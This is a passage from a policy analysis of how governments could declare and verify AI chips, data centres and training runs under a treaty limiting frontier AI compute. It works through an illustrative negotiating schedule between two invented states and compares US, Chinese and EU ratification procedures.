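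Each party would have 120 days from entry into force to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections. Parties would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Before any training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, they would also submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

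A new technical body would receive these declarations, but it would have to pass all of them unfiltered to the United States and China. It could not keep either country's data from the other, which the confidential institution that Carnegie and Carson proposed might be able to do. Challenge inspections would need the consent of the treaty's executive council, which would at first consist only of those two countries. Either could block an inspection of its own sites, much as North Korea could under the compromise of October 2008.

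Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual path to the treaty, which they call hypothetical and do not recommend. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration and share limited data about chips. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering the systems' capabilities, hardware and data centre locations. The reports would leave out algorithms and model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. The governments would also notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps. Each government would therefore reveal its data centres' locations before the other had any treaty obligations.

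Another appendix estimates that authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would need about two years to find the remaining chips. This is hard to reconcile with a complete register after 120 days. An honest government's first declaration would probably contain gaps, which other governments might mistake for cheating.

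Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar compute limit and asks how it should end. In the first of two stages, states would keep to the limit while a new organisation worked out when they could safely relax it. Finke recommends that this stage last five years, with a possible two-year extension and a right to withdraw on four months' notice. The two-stage design postpones deciding the conditions for relaxing the limit and does not provide for disclosure in steps.

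Finke also wants governments to publish plans for how they would act internationally once advanced AI exists, and suggests that the treaty could require a report from every signatory before the limit is relaxed. Governments could also publish such plans before signing. The plans would show what each state expected and feared from AI without exposing its facilities, though Fearon's doubts about announcements that governments lose nothing by making would apply.

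### What inspectors need to know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state used its chips as it declared, and that it has no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A state therefore has to declare both its chips and how it uses them.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose locating the chips on a starting date, using states' own reports and physical inspections, and monitoring them from then on. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers can spread training across several sites. Each data centre would record what its chips did. Inspectors would check the record and work out whether any unexplained time was long enough for a banned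 training run.

The more chips a country has, the larger the share of their use inspectors must account for. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 278,000 chip-hours. A site with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors who can account for 62 per cent of those hours can rule out a banned run that month. In a country with a million chips, they would have to account for more than 99.96 per cent. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because a cheat would find it hard to combine scattered idle minutes into one training run, but unexplained hours also add up from month to month.

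Many of the checking methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues think states could start whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work with relatively little preparation, but could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper had not been peer reviewed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and a way of locating chips from their response times as non-invasive but novel.

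Researchers are still adding to the options for verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) offers a taxonomy of verification and enforcement mechanisms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check limits on research, and suggests that detailed verification proposals can make discussions of an agreement more concrete. Such proposals should also help with disclosure, since a government can hardly judge the risk of declaring something before it knows how others would check it.

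### Five kinds of declaration

| | What a rival would learn | How inspectors could check it | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | The size of the programme, and who is ahead | Sales and factory records, though these miss smuggled chips | Within months |
| **Data centres** | Where to spy, sabotage or attack | Satellites for large sites; small ones are hard to find | Capacity within months, locations over years |
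| **Training runs** | What a developer is building, and perhaps how | Access to the chips' activity, or to staff | Plans within weeks, methods more slowly |
| **Test results** | Dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards | Proof that the tested model is the one in use | With each new version, and sometimes sooner |
| **Military use** | What the armed forces depend on | Very little, because civilian and military software can run on the same chips | Possibly overnight |

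AI chips are the best place to start. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. They propose tracing the chips through several years of sales records. These records would also make past holdings of chips easier to check than past holdings of tanks, although China's own chip industry is growing.

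Smuggling is harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Chinese government may not know the total, and an honest declaration would show American officials how many chips had got past their export controls. China would probably want the United States to promise not to use the figures to tighten those controls, and any American administration would find that promise hard to make.

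Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size, heat and electricity supply. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s draws only about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, so it could fit in an ordinary industrial building. It could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Capacity figures also go out of date quickly. Finke cites a frontier data centre built in about four months.

A test result can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because users may later discover a prompt that makes it perform much better. Military use is the least promising subject for a declaration. The draft treaty would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, but Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might find this unfair.

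### An illustrative schedule for a limit on compute

The following schedule is an illustration with invented states and figures, and no government has proposed it. Two states, A and B, are negotiating a limit on the number of AI chips each may operate. Each would have to switch off any chips above the limit, and inspectors would seal them.

| Month | Step | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | A and B privately agree on principles, including a counting date six months before the talks and rules for checking the count | The two delegations learn the principles |
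| **4** | They exchange conditional offers simultaneously | Each delegation learns the other's offer |
| **4, same day** | Each seals an inventory of its chips on the counting date and hands over a hash commitment | Nobody else sees the contents |
| **5–9** | Each briefs selected legislators in confidence | Legislators learn the offers, their own country's total and the inspection rules |
| **10** | Both publish rounded totals and the draft text | The public can judge the terms, but not locate the chips |
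| **12** | They sign and open their inventories | Each state gets the other's full data, except for sensitive sites, which only an inspectorate sees |
| **13–18** | Inspectors check the data, then the legislatures vote and the treaty enters into force | Governments and legislators learn the results before the vote |

In month 4, A offers to accept a ceiling of 10 million chips if B accepts 2.5 million. B offers to accept 3.5 million if A accepts 8 million. They settle on 9 million for A and 3 million for B. During these talks, A believes B had between 2 and 5 million chips on the counting date, so it cannot tell whether a ceiling of 3 million would require B to give up any chips. A finds out two months before signature, when B publishes its total of 3 million and A can still ask for different terms.

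By signature both states have bought more chips, and B has moved half a million abroad:

| Millions of chips | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| **Held on the counting date** | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| **Acquired since** | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| **Destroyed, with proof** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Moved abroad** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **In the country at signature** | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| **Ceiling** | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| **Must switch off, counting only chips in the country at signature** | 4.5 | 0.5 |
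| **Must switch off, counting only the sealed inventory** | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Must switch off, counting the sealed inventory and later purchases, less chips destroyed** | 4.5 | 1.0 |

If the treaty counted only chips in the country at signature, B would halve its cut by moving chips abroad, as the Soviet Union reduced its cut by moving tanks. A past counting date alone does not solve the problem, because stocks of AI chips are growing and it would leave out 4 million chips that A had bought since. The last rule holds each state responsible for every chip it held on the counting date or acquired later, unless it can prove it destroyed the chip.

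A and B agree on the checks in the first month so that these are not left until after the declaration, as they were between North Korea and the United States. They seal their inventories on the day they exchange offers, so that neither can adjust its figures after seeing what the other wants. Legislators hear the terms while their governments can still change them, and they vote after the inspections, whereas the Senate voted on the INF Treaty before inspections began. To hold inspections before the vote, A and B would have to apply the inspection rules provisionally from signature.

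Suppose sellers' records then show that B had received 3.4 million chips by the counting date. B would have to account for the missing 400,000, perhaps by showing that they had broken or that it had resold them. If it could not, A could refuse to ratify.

### Espionage, targets and company secrets

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between verification and security is more severe for some declarations than for others. A national total gives an attacker little help, and foreign satellites can already see the largest data centres. The trade-off is most severe for small clusters and military sites, because inspectors most need help finding them and a state loses most by revealing them.

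The MIRI draft makes this trade-off worse because it would allow parties to sabotage, seize or, as a last resort, bomb facilities being used to develop superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gathering chips in declared facilities would make them easier to disable, and they see this vulnerability as a deterrent to cheating. A government that thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone might agree, but one that thought the danger remote would see its declaration as a list of targets.

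In the illustrative schedule, A and B reduce this exposure by publishing only totals and giving the locations of sensitive sites only to an inspectorate. This works only if the inspectorate can keep secrets from its most powerful members, and the MIRI draft would forbid it from doing so. Inspectors might also be spies, or their equipment might leak data. Baker and colleagues recommend vetting monitoring devices extensively and limiting verification to very large uses of compute.

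Private companies own many of the chips and nearly all the valuable training methods. Under the MIRI draft, a Chinese official could examine an American company's training code on site. The official could not take a storage device out but could remember a useful method. Before signature, A and B therefore ask only about chips and sites. They would need to check code and data only if the treaty also limited individual training runs, and those checks could wait until the treaty was in force.

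Governments would first have to get the information from companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought an international agency could build on national rules requiring companies to report large training runs, data centres, security measures and test results. He wrote this before President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The US government would probably now need new legislation before it could prepare a reliable inventory, so Congress would be involved well before it received any treaty.

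### Hidden chips and states that join only to learn

A state could also leave chips off its inventory. In *Part III* of a study of tamper-resistant devices for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international registry of chip factories, chips and data centres, partly to stop states from stockpiling unmonitored chips. The risk depends on what the treaty limits. If State B hid 3,000 of its 3 million chips, its declaration would be 99.9 per cent accurate, and the national ceiling would be almost unaffected. But 3,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about four days.

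The same hidden chips would need more than ten years to reach a threshold of 10²⁷ operations. Negotiators who set a higher threshold could therefore tolerate less accurate declarations. But better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same compute, so a high threshold would protect people less each year. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold for this reason and would also restrict research into better algorithms, which is even harder to verify than chip use.

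A state might also join the talks to collect information and then leave. Before month 12 in the illustration, it would learn little more than the other side's offer and a rounded total. The risk is greater between signature and entry into force, when each state has most of the other's data but can still decline to ratify. The MIRI draft would make a withdrawing party give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but those rules would not bind a state that had only signed. A and B can limit the damage by opening their inventories in equal portions, though some risk will remain if they want their legislators to see inspection results before voting.

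Honest disclosure can harm a state's bargaining position too. If A had feared that B owned 5 million chips, learning that B had only 3 million might persuade A that it could win a race and did not need a treaty. B therefore has less reason to disclose its total if it is further behind than A believes. Exchanging totals only after both states have made offers, as A and B do here, might remedy this, because A would then have to withdraw an offer it had already made.

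### When AI moves faster than ratification

A and B take 18 months to bring their treaty into force, which would be fast for a treaty of this kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years from opening for signature to entry into force. At the fastest pace Finke cites, a state could build several data centres, one after another, in 18 months. A new training method might also make the agreed limit obsolete in that time.

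The two states could freeze purchases of new chips when they exchange offers, or apply the ceiling provisionally from signature. They could also write a treaty that officials can update. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, and the change could stand for up to 30 days without the executive council's approval. The council could amend even the main articles by consensus.

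Letting the American and Chinese governments amend the treaty themselves would be quick, but the Senate would be approving a text they could later rewrite without its consent. Senators fought hard over the interpretation of the INF Treaty, so they would be unlikely to give up control of the text itself. A narrower power to adjust thresholds, within a range the Senate had approved, would be easier to defend.

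### How the United States could consent

The president could submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, which needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Alternatively, the president could ask both houses of Congress to approve it by ordinary legislation, as they did with the interim agreement on strategic missiles in 1972. Such a bill needs only simple majorities, although ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Either route would give legislators the full text before the United States was bound.

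A president can also conclude an executive agreement on his own authority, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement. But a ceiling on privately owned chips would probably require new legislation, so Congress would get a vote anyway. For military systems, a 1961 arms control law also bars the executive from accepting obligations that limit American armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with Congress's authorisation.

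Finally, the president could make a non-binding political commitment, which needs no vote, as Obama did with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. No general law then required him to submit non-binding deals to Congress, so Congress passed a special law that year requiring him to send it the deal and all its annexes within five days.

In December 2022, Congress amended the Case-Zablocki Act, first passed in 1972. Since September 2023, the secretary of state has had to send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees, every month, the texts of the international agreements that the United States concluded in the previous month, with an explanation of the legal authority for each. The secretary must also send non-binding instruments that could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or that a senior member of either committee has asked about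 in writing. Side letters and annexes count as part of the text. The State Department must publish the texts within 120 days of their taking effect.

The State Department does not have to publish classified texts or agreements on military operations, though Congress can receive classified material separately. The rules on non-binding instruments also exclude those made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon could therefore make a non-binding arrangement with China on military AI that the State Department would not have to report under this act.

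The Case-Zablocki Act applies after the United States has concluded a deal, so it does not require the president to show Congress an opening offer or a draft. The 2015 trade law did require early disclosure, but it covered only trade agreements, and its fast-track procedure expired in 2021. If A in the illustration were the United States, however, its month-1 agreement with B on counting and inspection rules would probably be reportable separately under the Case-Zablocki Act. Congress would receive the rules within weeks, and the public might see them before the main agreement was signed, unless the two governments classified them.

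### China and the European Union

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the State Council approves many lesser ones. The Standing Committee publishes the treaties it ratifies, but the government has no general duty to publish drafts. The Communist Party's leaders would settle the main terms before either body acted. Their approval would make a late rejection unlikely, but foreign negotiators would find it hard to tell a real domestic constraint from a bargaining claim.

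In the EU, member governments acting through the Council authorise the Commission to negotiate, and later decide whether to sign and conclude the agreement. The European Parliament would have a right to information throughout the talks. It must consent to most agreements that affect EU legislation, but has no vote on those that deal only with foreign and security policy. National security remains a matter for the member states, so the EU could probably not declare military data centres on their behalf. France or Germany would have to declare its own, and some national parliaments might then have to ratify the agreement too.
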